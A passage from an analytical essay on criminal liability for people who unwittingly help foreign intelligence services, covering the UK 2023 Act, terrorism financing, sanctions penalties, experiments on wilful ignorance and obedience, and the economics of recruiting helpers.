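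| Defendant | Knew about the link to Russia before the fire? | Convicted of the fire? | Convicted of an offence under the 2023 Act? | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | Yes | Yes | Yes, preparing further attacks | 17 years |
| Reeves | No | Yes | Yes, agreeing to accept a benefit from a foreign intelligence service | 12 years |
| Mensah | No | Yes | No | 9 years |
| Rose | No | Yes | No | 8 years, plus 10 months for carrying a knife |
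| Asmena | No | Yes | No | 7 years |

Reeves's second conviction related to a later plot to kidnap a Russian dissident and burn his Mayfair businesses. By then Reeves was "fully aware of who was behind Earl's requests" and had boasted about it to a friend. So both men convicted under the 2023 Act knew who the client was, and the case didn't test whether a jury would convict someone who merely ought to have known.

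Counter Terrorism Policing reported that the jury acquitted Paul English, 61, who drove the others to the warehouse and back. He had given the arsonists as much practical help as anyone except the man who lit the fire, but the charge against him depended on what he knew about the journey.

Prosecutors could have asked for heavier sentences on the ground that Mensah, Rose and Asmena ought to have known that they were working for a foreign power. They didn't, and the argument would have been difficult, because a helper can have reason to think a job is criminal without having reason to think a foreign power is behind it. An offer of £20,000 to burn down a warehouse is obviously criminal, but it could just as easily come from an insurance fraudster or a rival gang as from Moscow. In an example from the official notes to the 2023 Act, a man sets up a shell company for an acquaintance at an embassy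 and asks no questions. Hall similarly points out that the acquaintance could be corrupt rather than a spy.

The prosecution did ask the judge to treat the arson as connected with terrorism for all five men, and here she held that their ignorance didn't matter. Unlike the statute on foreign powers, the statute on terrorist connections doesn't expressly require that the offender knew or ought to have known of the link. Reeves's barrister argued that there could be no terrorism without a terrorist purpose. The judge compared the men to a burglar paid to steal a locked case without being told that it holds medicine for a gravely ill person. He "takes the briefcase as he finds it", she said, because he has agreed to steal it for the price. She then reduced the ruling's effect because the men hadn't known of the connection, and it added only moderately to the three arsonists' sentences.

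That reasoning is persuasive when applied to people who have already agreed to commit a serious crime. It is fair for someone who burns down a building for a stranger to bear the risk that the stranger's reasons are worse than he imagined. He may also be easier to deter, since he knows he is committing a crime and could learn from cases like this one that an anonymous client may be a terrorist. None of this applies to the birdwatcher, who hasn't agreed to do anything wrong.

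### Verdicts since Leyton

By 16 December 2025, according to the Home Office, prosecutors had charged ten people under the 2023 Act and courts had convicted four. One of the four, Howard Phillips, had offered his services to two undercover British officers he believed were Russian agents. He had still meant to help a foreign service, which is all that the first offence in section 3 requires.

In November 2026 a jury found two Iranian men, Mostafa Sepahvand and Farhad Manesh, guilty of spying for Iran. Al-Monitor's *Iran pair guilty of spying on London-based journalists 'for Tehran'* (2026) reported that they had carried out surveillance and reconnaissance on targets including two journalists and a lawyer, and that Sepahvand was also prepared to commit physical attacks. The journalists worked for a Persian-language broadcaster, according to ABC News' *London court finds 2 Iranian men guilty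 of spying for Tehran* (2026).

Verdicts like this can reveal little about the words "ought reasonably to know", because English juries don't give reasons. When a charge allows either state of mind, the public can't tell from a guilty verdict whether the jurors thought the defendant knew or only that he should have known.

None of these defendants resembles Hall's birdwatcher. Prosecutors may be leaving naive helpers alone, as Hall expected, or the police may not have found any. Either way, the courts have not yet had to decide how much protection the qualifier gives.

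### Reasonable cause to suspect

British terrorism law sets a lower threshold. Section 17 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to arrange for money to reach somebody while knowing, or having "reasonable cause to suspect", that it may be used for terrorism. The maximum sentence is 14 years. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court decided whether a defendant must actually have suspected that the money might be used for terrorism.

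Sally Lane and John Letts, a couple from Oxford, sent or tried to send money to their son Jack, who had gone to Syria, where prosecutors said he had joined Islamic State. They knew who would receive the money, but argued that they could be guilty only if they had actually suspected that it might pay for terrorism.

The justices disagreed, holding that it is enough if the information available to the defendant would give a reasonable person cause to suspect. Parliament had replaced an earlier requirement of knowledge or actual suspicion, so the justices would not restore it. They added that this wasn't strict liability, because the jury still has to consider what information the defendant had. In 2019 a jury convicted the couple on one charge, over a transfer of £223, and they received suspended sentences of 15 months.

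The method is much the same as in the 2023 Act. The jury considers what a reasonable person would have made of the facts the helper had. But here the reasonable person only has to suspect, and only that the money "may" go to terrorism. Hall notes that suspicion is not enough under the 2023 Act. Facts that pointed to a 30 per cent chance that the money would go to terrorism, for example, would probably give cause for suspicion, but nobody could sensibly say that the sender ought to have known.

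*Lane and Letts* also strengthens his doubts about the qualifier. The Supreme Court could have protected two parents who said they had suspected nothing, but it declined because of the words Parliament had chosen. A court following the same approach would probably read "ought reasonably to know" as an objective test too, whatever ministers said about dupes.

### Serious negligence

The European Union's Directive 2024/1226 requires member states to make it a crime to violate EU sanctions. The requirement covers most violations, such as making funds available to a person on the sanctions list, only when they are intentional. For trade in military goods and in "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, states must also punish serious negligence. An exporter of machine tools who never asks why a small trading company in Central Asia suddenly wants fifty of them may therefore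 be guilty of a crime even if he believed the company's story.

The directive leaves national law to define serious negligence, which normally means a gross departure from the care one should take. This is stricter than the British test in that an exporter can be at fault for failing to seek information he never had, whereas the qualifier in the 2023 Act limits the jury to what the helper knew. It is more lenient in that an ordinary lapse is not enough.

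It makes sense to expect more of these exporters than of the birdwatcher. They deal in goods on a published list, usually as a business, and can learn the rules before they start. The directive requires states to allow prison sentences for the negligent offence, but states can set the maximum.

### Fines without fault

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can impose a civil penalty on a firm that broke financial sanctions rules without knowing it. The office doesn't even have to prove that the firm was negligent. The usual maximum in 2025 was $377,700 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more.

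In 2019 the cosmetics company e.l.f. agreed to pay $996,080 over 156 shipments of false eyelashes, which it had bought from two suppliers in China that used materials from North Korea. The company had not questioned the product in its audits, and had unwittingly helped American money reach North Korea. It reported the breaches itself, and the Treasury didn't regard them as egregious. The penalty calculation therefore started at about $2.2 million, half the value of the goods, and the final figure was 45 per cent of that starting amount. The statutory maximum was about $40 million, so the company's state of mind and its conduct afterwards greatly reduced the penalty, although they were no defence.

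Britain moved to the same system on 15 June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Until then, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation had to show that a firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was in breach. Parliament removed that requirement for civil penalties, which at the time could reach £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever was greater.

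Neither country sends people to prison on this basis. An American prosecutor must prove that the defendant broke sanctions wilfully, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In Britain the main criminal offences still require knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect, and generally carry a maximum of seven years.

### Why firms pay and people don't go to prison

Strict liability does not deter an unwitting individual, but it can change how a firm behaves because a firm deals with so many strangers. A bank may have no reason to suspect any particular payment and still be sure that some of its payments are going to prohibited recipients.

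Suppose a bank handles a million payments a year, that one in 100,000 breaks sanctions, and that the regulator discovers half of these and fines the bank £100,000 for each. The bank should expect ten breaches and £500,000 in fines. If a screening system costs £300,000 a year and stops eight of the ten breaches, it saves £400,000 in fines and is worth buying. The bank doesn't need to know which payments are bad. For a landlord who lets one flat with the same odds, the expected fine is 50p, so a £20 check isn't worth buying.

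Knowledge is also harder to prove inside a large company. One employee may know the customer and another may know the goods, but nobody knows both. If a regulator had to find a single person who understood the whole transaction, a company could avoid penalties by keeping its departments from sharing information, much as a hirer keeps helpers ignorant by giving each of them only a fragment of the task.

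A fine is also easier to correct than a prison sentence, and it carries less stigma. A company that has done its best can absorb a modest fine, but a person can't get back two years spent in prison. Judges have resisted strict liability where a conviction could lead to prison. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of Stephanie Sweet, a teacher who had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The judges held that courts should presume Parliament meant to require a mental element when a criminal statute doesn't mention one. Canada's Supreme Court went further in 1985, ruling it unconstitutional to attach imprisonment to an offence for which lack of fault is no defence.

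In 2007 the English Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for possessing a stun gun, although they said they thought it was a torch. Fines without fault can be unfair too. The American and British penalties both apply to individuals, who may have no compliance department and make very few transactions. Banks may also protect themselves by turning away honest customers from countries that look risky, and those customers have no way to prove the bank wrong.

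### The standards compared

In this table, "only if reasonable" means that a reasonable person with the same facts would not have known either. The first six rows are British.

| Law | What the authorities must prove | Maximum penalty | Is ignorance of the hirer a defence? | Is ignorance of the purpose a defence? | Is ignorance of the act a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally assisting a foreign intelligence service or designated body | The helper meant to assist it materially | 14 years | Yes | No, if he meant to help it | No, if he meant to help it |
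| Conduct likely to assist one | The helper knew, or ought to have known, that the conduct was likely to assist it | 14 years | Only if reasonable | Only if he reasonably didn't see that the task would help | Only if he reasonably didn't see that the task would help |
| Taking a benefit from one | The helper knew, or ought to have known, the source, and it wasn't fair payment for lawful goods or services | 14 years, or 10 for agreeing to take it | Only if reasonable | No | No |
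| Longer sentence for a foreign power link | The offender knew, or ought to have known, that he was acting for a foreign power, or meant to benefit one | The maximum for the underlying crime | Only if reasonable | No | Depends on the underlying crime |
| Longer sentence for a terrorist connection | The crime was in fact connected with terrorism | The maximum for the underlying crime | No, but it may reduce the increase | No, but it may reduce the increase | Depends on the underlying crime |
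| Arranging funds for terrorism | The helper knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that the money might be used for terrorism | 14 years | Only if he had no reasonable cause to suspect | Only if he had no reasonable cause to suspect | Only if he had no reasonable cause to suspect |
| EU offence of trading in military or dual-use goods through serious negligence | The trade broke sanctions and the trader was seriously negligent | Prison, with the limit set by each state | Yes, unless seriously negligent | Usually no, if the sale was banned whatever its purpose | Yes, unless seriously negligent |
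| American civil penalty for breaking sanctions | The breach | $377,700 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater (2025) | No, but it may reduce the fine | No, but it may reduce the fine | No, but it may reduce the fine |
| British civil penalty for breaking financial sanctions | The breach, on the balance of probabilities | £1 million or half the breach, whichever is greater (2022) | No, but it may reduce the fine | No, but it may reduce the fine | No, but it may reduce the fine |

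## Judging what a helper could have inferred

A rule that punishes people who should have known is fair only if they had evidence to infer it from. A detail that looks damning in court may have been present in thousands of honest jobs. But some helpers who had grounds for suspicion will have preferred not to look into them.

### How much a warning sign is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate when new evidence arrives. It takes the odds before the evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false:

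odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign in a hostile job ÷ chance of the sign in an honest job)

Suppose that one photography job in 100,000 serves a hostile hirer, and that some warning sign, such as an odd method of payment, appears in half of hostile jobs and one in a hundred honest ones. The sign is then 50 times likelier in a hostile job. Suppose also that there are two more signs, equally strong and independent of the first and of each other. All these figures are invented. This is what they would mean for ten million jobs:

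| Signs present | Hostile jobs | Honest jobs | Chance that such a job is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking for any | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The first | 50 | 99,999 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| The first and second | 25 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 41 |
| All three | about 12 | about 10 | about 5 in 9 |

One sign makes a job 50 times more likely to be hostile, but the job is still almost certainly honest. If the law required everyone to refuse a job after one sign, people would turn down about 2,000 honest jobs for each hostile one. If it required refusal after two signs, they would turn down 40 honest jobs for each hostile one. If it required refusal only after all three, people would rarely turn down honest jobs, but they would still accept the seven-eighths of hostile jobs that don't show all three signs.

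The multiplication works only if the signs are independent. Many honest people who care about privacy both pay in cryptocurrency and refuse to give a surname. If every client who did one also did the other, the second sign would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 1 in 2,000. Five suspicious features of a job listed by a prosecutor may therefore be no stronger evidence than one of them alone.

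A jury is also badly placed to do this calculation. Jurors already know that the job was hostile, so the signs seem to make that obvious, and they never meet the other 40 people who saw the same two signs while photographing a building for an estate agent.

### What a duty to suspect could require

At 1 in 2,000, the photographer had little cause for suspicion. At 1 in 41 he may have had cause to wonder, and at 5 in 9 he had good reason to think something was wrong. No statute sets a percentage, and the right threshold depends partly on how much harm the job could do.

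Parameswaran (2021), in *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*, offers a way to set the threshold. He treats a mental standard as a minimum level of belief, running from zero for strict liability to near certainty for knowledge. Recklessness falls at the point where the risk of harm begins to outweigh the benefit of the act:

threshold = benefit if honest ÷ (benefit if honest + harm if hostile)

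If an honest set of photographs is worth £50 to society and a hostile set does £20,000 of harm, the threshold for refusing is a 1 in 401 chance that the set is hostile. The photographer may go ahead after one sign but not after two. If the hostile set would do £1 million of harm, the threshold falls to about 1 in 20,000, and one sign is enough reason to refuse. This matches the common view that people should be more careful with parcels than with postcards. But the helper has to know how bad the harm could be, and someone who sees only a fragment of the plan often can't tell.

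A helper also needs to know what a sign means. If he doesn't know how embassies house their staff, an honest client and a spy seem to him equally likely to ask for a flat, so he would put the likelihood ratio at one. The qualifier in Britain's 2023 Act protects him only if the jury uses his likelihood ratios as well as the facts he knew.

### Why smaller fragments carry fewer signs

Now suppose that three helpers each do part of one job, and each sees a different one of the three signs. Someone who saw all three signs would put the chance that the job was hostile at 5 in 9. Each helper, even reasoning perfectly, would put it at about 1 in 2,000. Together they have enough evidence to stop the plan, but none of them has much reason to refuse. A helper whose part shows no sign would stay at the starting figure of 1 in 100,000.

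The small size of a task is also weak evidence that the client is dishonest. Honest clients often divide their work, as they do on labelling platforms, so small, unexplained tasks are normal in that market.

A "should have known" rule therefore becomes less effective as the pieces get smaller. A jury that considers only what each helper saw will acquit all three, while a jury that considers the assembled plan may convict all three for failing to notice things that somebody else saw. The rule works better against a helper who does several pieces and realises they are for the same client. If he does all three, he has seen everything that a person doing the whole job would have seen.

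### Whether people look when they can

So far we have assumed that a helper draws whatever conclusion the evidence supports. Economists have tested whether people want the evidence at all. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave each $5. When participants could see all the payoffs, 74 per cent chose B.

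Another group could see only their own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, so A, which paid the chooser more, might also be better for the stranger. Participants could click a button for free to see which version applied. According to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44 per cent chose without clicking. In the version where A hurt the stranger, only 37 per cent now chose B. Everyone in that version who hadn't clicked took the extra dollar, while three-quarters of those who had clicked gave it up.

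Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people share fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. But some participants may have stayed ignorant because clicking to reveal the other person's payoffs took a little effort and delayed the payment, or because people often feel less guilty about what they fail to do than about what they do. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed most of these differences by giving each chooser two folders, one labelled as revealing the other person's payoffs and one as not revealing them. Opening either took the same effort, and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Still, 53 per cent opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and fair choices fell from 78 per cent to 22 per cent. The experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made no choice and just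 received money.

The best overall figures come from *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received the information. That is less than half the 37-point fall in the original experiment.

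These two averages give a rough estimate of how much the missing information matters to those who avoid it. If the people who looked would have acted the same anyway, the whole fall came from the 40 per cent who didn't look. Dividing 15.6 by 40 gives 39 per cent, so about two in five avoiders would have acted generously if someone had told them. A lawmaker should therefore expect that making helpers look would change some avoiders' decisions, but not most.

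The share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the 14 studies of the original game for which Grossman and Hua had figures. They report that people avoid information less when it costs less and more when they are short of time. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to make an active choice, and further still when the information appeared by default. In another, it fell substantially when the decision to look and the decision about money were on separate screens. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants, found no clear effect.

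Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited memory or short-sighted reasoning, rather than excuse-making, may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance in these games. That matters in court, because a helper who scrolled past the client's name may have been avoiding it or may just have been tired. The wilful blindness test is at least meant to separate the two, since it requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. Under that test, somebody who never clicked the button would probably count as merely ignorant, but somebody who opened the folder marked "do not reveal" would be less likely to.

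### Doing only part of the harm

Dana and colleagues also tested a decision split between two people. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the test with two choosers, Alice and Bob, and a third person, Cindy, who loses out only if both choose selfishly. Each chooser was much more likely to be selfish than when choosing alone.

This looks like evidence that people behave worse when they share the blame, but part of the change could be sensible reasoning. If Alice expects Bob to be kind, she can expect her own selfish choice to do Cindy no harm. A helper given one part of a hostile job might likewise go along because he expects someone else to refuse, which would make the plan fail. He will be wrong if all the other helpers reason the same way.

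The best-known evidence on partial roles comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. He told participants to give a man electric shocks, supposedly as part of a study of memory. The shocks rose with each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks weren't real. In the usual version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

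In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes a variation of his experiment in which the participant only read out the memory test while somebody else gave the shocks. 37 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. Afterwards they said the responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch. Milgram thought this arrangement was "dangerously typical" of a complex society, where people are often intermediate links in a chain.

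Milgram's participants could hear the man cry out from another room. They knew what the shocks were supposed to be doing to him and how their own task fitted in. They weren't unwitting helpers, so the experiment is about responsibility. Dividing work into small fragments makes it harder for a helper to work out what is going on, and Milgram's result suggests that it may also make him care less once he has worked it out. If so, telling a helper what his fragment is for won't always be enough to make him stop.

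*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 740 participants from 21 versions of the experiment. An indirect role still predicted obedience after the analysis allowed for 13 other features, including how close the participant was to the victim. But only one of the 21 versions gave participants an indirect role, so the pooled analysis can't show whether the result would hold elsewhere. That version also put the participant alongside actors posing as fellow volunteers. In another version, the actors urged a participant who was giving the shocks himself to carry on, and 29 of 40 did. Some of the rise from 25 to 37 in the number who obeyed could therefore have come from the actors' presence rather than the smaller task.

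The experiments as a whole are open to doubt. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have been sceptical about the set-up, and that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than the published procedure allowed. A participant who suspected that the shocks were fake had less reason to stop.

The most useful comparison for gig work may be the versions of Milgram's experiment in which the experimenter left the room. When participants could reach him only by telephone, 9 of 40 continued to the highest shock, and when he left recorded instructions, 15 of 40 did. An online client is also absent, and a worker can stop working for him without an awkward conversation. None of the 21 versions combined an absent experimenter with a subsidiary task, which would be the closest match to a fragment of a job posted on a website.

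Later work on obedience gives some support to the idea that a person's role matters. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, pointed out that Milgram's "teachers" only checked answers and never taught. In their own experiment, 36 of 40 people in the checking role continued to 150 volts, where the experiment stopped. They expected people who had first taught the student to refuse more often, and their results partly confirmed this. Someone who has dealt with the victim in a fuller role may feel more responsible for him, but a helper who does a small part of the work may never meet the victim.

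*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes experiments in which volunteers sent real shocks to another person. Those following orders showed a weaker sense of control and responsibility, and less empathy, than those who chose freely. Of about 800 volunteers, only 27 disobeyed. People who volunteer for an experiment may be unusually willing to do as they are told, but those who take on paid errands have some of the same reasons to comply.

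### Who has a reason to find out

The law can make ignorance more or less attractive to people who would rather not know. In *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance* (2007), Assaf Hamdani argued that a law requiring a guilty mind (mens rea, the mental element of an offence) assures ignorant people that they won't be punished for doing the prohibited thing, so it gives them no reason to find out the facts. In his view, strict liability can lead people who really are ignorant to find out, in addition to the benefit lawyers usually cite, which is that prosecutors don't have to prove what someone was thinking.

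Hamdani doesn't conclude that strict liability is always better, because people sometimes have a financial reason to check even when the criminal law doesn't require it. Someone who buys a used car without checking its history, for instance, may lose it to the rightful owner. Hamdani expects strict liability to be most useful where people lose almost nothing by staying ignorant. In one of his examples, a shop selling alcohol earns as much from a 16-year-old as from an adult, so without a penalty it has little financial reason to ask anybody's age.

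Gig workers are in much the same position as that shop. They earn the same fee whether or not they know who the client is, and finding out takes unpaid time. Hamdani's argument therefore seems at first to support strict liability for helpers.

The earlier example of the £200 job shows how much checking it would buy. With a 5 per cent chance of a £100,000 penalty and a gain of £200, a hostile job costs the woman £4,800 on balance. Under strict liability, a check that always revealed the truth would be worth these amounts to her:

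| What she has noticed | Chance that the job is hostile | Value of the check to her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 5p |
| One sign | about 1 in 2,000 | £2.40 |
| Two signs | about 1 in 41 | £117 |

If the check costs £20, she will buy it only after two signs. Under a pure knowledge requirement, the check isn't worth even £2.40 as protection from prison, because she can't be convicted of helping a client she doesn't know is hostile. It could even make her worse off. If it showed that the client was hostile, she would have to give up the £200 or start committing a crime.

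No real check perfectly separates hostile clients from honest ones. A worker can ask the client, but a hostile client with a prepared story gives the same answer as an honest one, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of one. A shopkeeper can at least ask for identification, but Figure Eight's labellers could not look up the client because the platform withheld its name. Strict liability could only have made them refuse the work or do it and risk sanctions.

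Parameswaran also disputes the economic argument. He shows that strict liability produces the right amount of checking only in special cases, because people disagree about how likely they are to be caught. Suppose two workers have each noticed one sign. The first thinks a hostile job carries a 50 per cent chance of conviction, so the perfect check is worth about £25 to her. The second puts the chance at one in a thousand. Her expected loss from a hostile job is £100, less than the £200 she gains, so she would take the job even if she knew it was hostile, and the check is worth nothing to her. Under the same law, the nervous worker investigates too much and the confident one too little.

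His own proposal combines a recklessness standard with a rule on wilful blindness, under which the court would treat a person who chose not to look as if she had looked and received bad news. In his model, this leads nearly everyone to check when checking is worthwhile. But the basic model assumes that the court can see exactly what the defendant believed at the time, and the cases in Kuala Lumpur and Ukraine show that real courts are far from being able to do so. He also finds that strict liability can be preferable where the penalty itself benefits the public, as a fine may. This is consistent with the present practice of fining firms without proof of fault.

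The legal theorist Alexander Sarch, who wrote *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), sets demanding conditions for when a failure to inquire should count as knowledge. As *Knowledge by Any Other Name* summarises them, the person must foresee the risk, know that she can investigate it without undue harm, fail in a duty to do so, and then go ahead while still aware of the risk.

These conditions suit fragmentary work better than strict liability does. The woman who has noticed nothing doesn't foresee any risk, so she has no duty to breach. The transcriber in the Kenyan refugee camp may have wondered what his recordings were for, but the platform gave him nobody to ask. A worker who has noticed two signs and could find out with a quick search has no such excuse. A drafter who wanted a duty to inquire could limit it to such workers and specify in the statute what inquiry would be enough.

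### From laboratory games to paid work

The stakes in the sharing experiments were small, so people's choices may show little more than what they like to think they would do. Participants gave up a dollar at most, and those in Larson and Capra's study earned about $10 on average, including $5 for turning up. In an online sharing game with 1,195 people, Espín and Jorrat (2025) found no significant difference in selfishness between those dividing a real £1 and those dividing an imaginary one.

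For the smallest gigs, though, a dollar is a substantial stake. It is four times what Premise typically paid for a task, and well above the pay for many labelling jobs. Grossman and Hua also list successful replications of the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so some of the people tested came from the workforce in question. The results are much less informative about someone offered £200, or someone who needs the job to pay the rent. These people would lose more by doing the right thing, and the research suggests that people avoid information more when being fair requires a larger sacrifice.

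The game's odds are less realistic than its money. Players knew there was an even chance that the selfish choice hurt somebody, whereas the chance in the invented photography market is 1 in 100,000, so a worker who checks every client will almost always find nothing. Most workers who stop checking will do so to save time rather than to protect their consciences. Avoidance in the laboratory also rises when the selfish choice is less likely to do harm, so the share of gig workers who don't look could easily be higher than 40 per cent, and their not looking would involve less guilt.

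The games also leave out the criminal law. A participant who learned the truth risked feeling mean or losing a dollar, whereas a helper who learns it may lose his defence. Some experiments let a third person punish the chooser, and this affected how many stayed ignorant. But a penalty in a game is a poor guide to how people would respond to a possible 14-year sentence, especially one they have never heard of.

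## Estimating how much a sanction hinders the hirer

Lawmakers punish collaborators to hinder the hirer, but the penalty hurts him only through his helpers. Some refuse the work, some ask for more money, and the police arrest others. A refusal means that the hirer won't pay what the helper would want, so the extra pay that helpers ask for measures much of the sanction's effect on the hirer.

### What helpers charge for the risk

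The formula for the £200 job gave the point at which a woman turns the work down. Turned round, it gives the extra pay she needs before she accepts:

extra pay = b × d × k × S

Here b is the probability she assigns to the job being hostile, and d is the chance that she is caught if it is. The chance that prosecutors then prove the mental element is k, and S is the penalty's monetary cost to her. The earlier formula combined d and k into one chance of conviction. Separating them is useful because legislators can change k by rewording the offence, whereas d depends mostly on the police.

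Suppose that d is 20 per cent and S is $500,000. These numbers are invented, and so are the values of k in the table:

| What the helper believes | Rule | b | k | Extra pay she asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the job is hostile | Knowledge required | 1 | 0.8 | $80,000 |
| She knows the job is hostile | Strict liability | 1 | 1 | $100,000 |
| She has noticed two warning signs | Should have known | 1 in 41 | 0.5 | about $1,220 |
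| She has noticed one warning sign | Strict liability | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | $50 |
| She suspects nothing | Knowledge required | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Under a knowledge requirement, a knowing helper costs the hirer $80,000 more than one who suspects nothing. Under strict liability, a knowing helper costs $99,950 more than one who has noticed a single sign, because prosecutors no longer lose the one case in five where they can't prove what she knew. On these numbers, strict liability would make deception more profitable, even though lawmakers might choose it to discourage deception.

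Most of the cost would also fall on other people. A woman who puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 can't tell the hostile job from the 1,999 honest ones that look the same, so she and everyone else doing such work would ask for the extra $50 every time. The 2,000 clients would pay $100,000 in total, and the hirer's share would be $50. The median listing on RentAHuman offered $25, so the surcharge would triple the price of a typical errand, and many honest clients would presumably stop hiring.

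### Why recruits are so cheap

A former Polish intelligence officer cited by RUSI thought money was the main motive in about 95 per cent of recruitment cases in Poland, so a model based on pay is a reasonable start. But actual payments are far below $80,000. In one case linked to Russian military intelligence, three saboteurs each received around $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker.

With k at 0.8 and S at $500,000, somebody who knowingly takes such a job for $1,000 must either think the chance of being caught is below 1 in 400 or care less about prison than the model assumes, as many teenagers probably do. Others may not know that the job is for Russia, and so count only the penalty for arson. RUSI partly blames the courts, because small penalties for the visible offence do little to deter people who do this for profit.

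Prices can be low even when most people are afraid, because the hirer pays only what the cheapest suitable recruit will accept. Suppose 1,000 people could do a job, and 999 of them put the chance of being caught at 20 per cent. The last puts it at one in a thousand, so he asks for only $400 and gets the work. A harsher sentence might terrify the other 999 without costing the hirer much. If only three people have the necessary access or skill, the hirer is much less likely to find a reckless one and may have to pay something like the full $80,000.

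The hirer can also promise the money and then keep it. RUSI's workshop participants said that recruits often don't receive what they were offered. If the hirer doesn't intend to pay, promising $80,000 costs him no more than promising $800, at least when he doesn't need the helper again.

Even if the hirer actually pays the premium, how much it hinders him depends on what the plan is worth to him. A state that badly wants one particular building destroyed can afford $80,000. It probably wouldn't pay that for each piece of graffiti, so the sanction is likely to discourage minor operations before important ones.

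### What secrecy costs an organisation

A hirer who keeps his helpers ignorant avoids the premium, but he may lose something in return. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a similar choice inside a criminal organisation. Each member can give another member information about himself, such as his whereabouts or incriminating evidence. The recipient can then punish him if he stops cooperating, but if the police catch the recipient, they also catch the member who gave him the information.

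In the model's simplest example, the organisation gains 1 from having a hold over a member and loses 2 when the police catch a member. Suppose Ann tells Bob her secret, and each independently has a one in four chance of being caught. Telling him hurts the organisation only if the police catch Bob and would otherwise have missed Ann, so the expected loss is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8. This is less than the gain of 1, so the organisation benefits from sharing the secret. When the police watch everyone equally, the model predicts either pairs who know only about each other or no sharing at all.

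The prediction changes if the police look for illegal activity instead of watching particular people. The organisation may then do best with a head who holds everybody's secrets and does nothing illegal himself. In the four-member example, Baccara and Bar-Isaac value this hierarchy at 3 and two separate pairs at 1/2. They seem to have left out the direct risk to the hierarchy's three active members. Including it reduces the hierarchy's value to 1.5, which is still better than the pairs.

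A head like this is hard to convict of arson or drug dealing because he does neither. But he knows everything, so he is a natural target for a law against knowingly assisting a hostile organisation.

The model doesn't describe unwitting helpers directly, because everyone in it knows that he belongs to a criminal organisation, but it does suggest where a hirer could use them. Members share secrets because they can't enforce their agreements in court and need some other hold over each other. A hirer needs no such hold over somebody doing an apparently lawful errand, since payment on completion is enough. Baccara and Bar-Isaac mention flying lessons taken to prepare for a terrorist attack, where the instructor would be the unwitting helper. It is much harder to keep a person ignorant if he has to recruit others, look after money unsupervised or change the plan when something goes wrong.

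Secrecy can also make an organisation worse at its work. Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, trace the usual statement of this trade-off between efficiency and security to a 2007 paper by Carlo Morselli and colleagues. They tested it by simulating drug-trafficking groups over five years, using records of a police investigation in Naples to set the size of the groups, their roles and their sales. "Efficient" groups shared information and traded freely. "Secure" groups recruited only people they trusted and kept members apart. Manzi and Calderoni ran each version 1,000 times, with a single wave of arrests or none:

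| Share of members arrested | Efficient groups still active after five years | Secure groups still active after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 85% | under 50% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

In the first set of runs, secrecy was a disadvantage until arrests became very heavy. In a second set, secure groups faced fewer and later raids, which is presumably why groups choose secrecy. These groups outlasted the efficient ones except when each raid took only a tenth of the members.

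These results probably overstate how much secrecy hinders a state. The researchers chose rules that made secure groups trade less and recruit more slowly, so the handicap comes partly from those assumptions. About 97 per cent of the groups that collapsed did so because their business failed, often after arrests had weakened it, but an intelligence service doesn't have to make a profit. A service that hires strangers through Telegram can also keep them apart without first finding people it trusts.

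Evidence from a drug network suggests that some outsiders are much more important than others. *Legitimate strengths in criminal networks* (Morselli and Giguere, 2006) examines a hashish-importing operation that investigators had monitored for two years. Most of the participants from legitimate occupations contributed little, but a minority brought in other people, including traffickers, and directed relationships among them. They probably could not have done this without knowing what the business was.

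### Allies who had to know

The Spanish conquest of Mexico depended on helpers of this more important kind. Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with too few men to defeat the Aztecs, and he needed interpreters and local armies. Malintzin, an enslaved Nahua woman given to the Spaniards that year, became his interpreter. The pay model fits her badly, because a slave has little chance to name a price. But anyone who interprets a negotiation learns who is negotiating and what they want.

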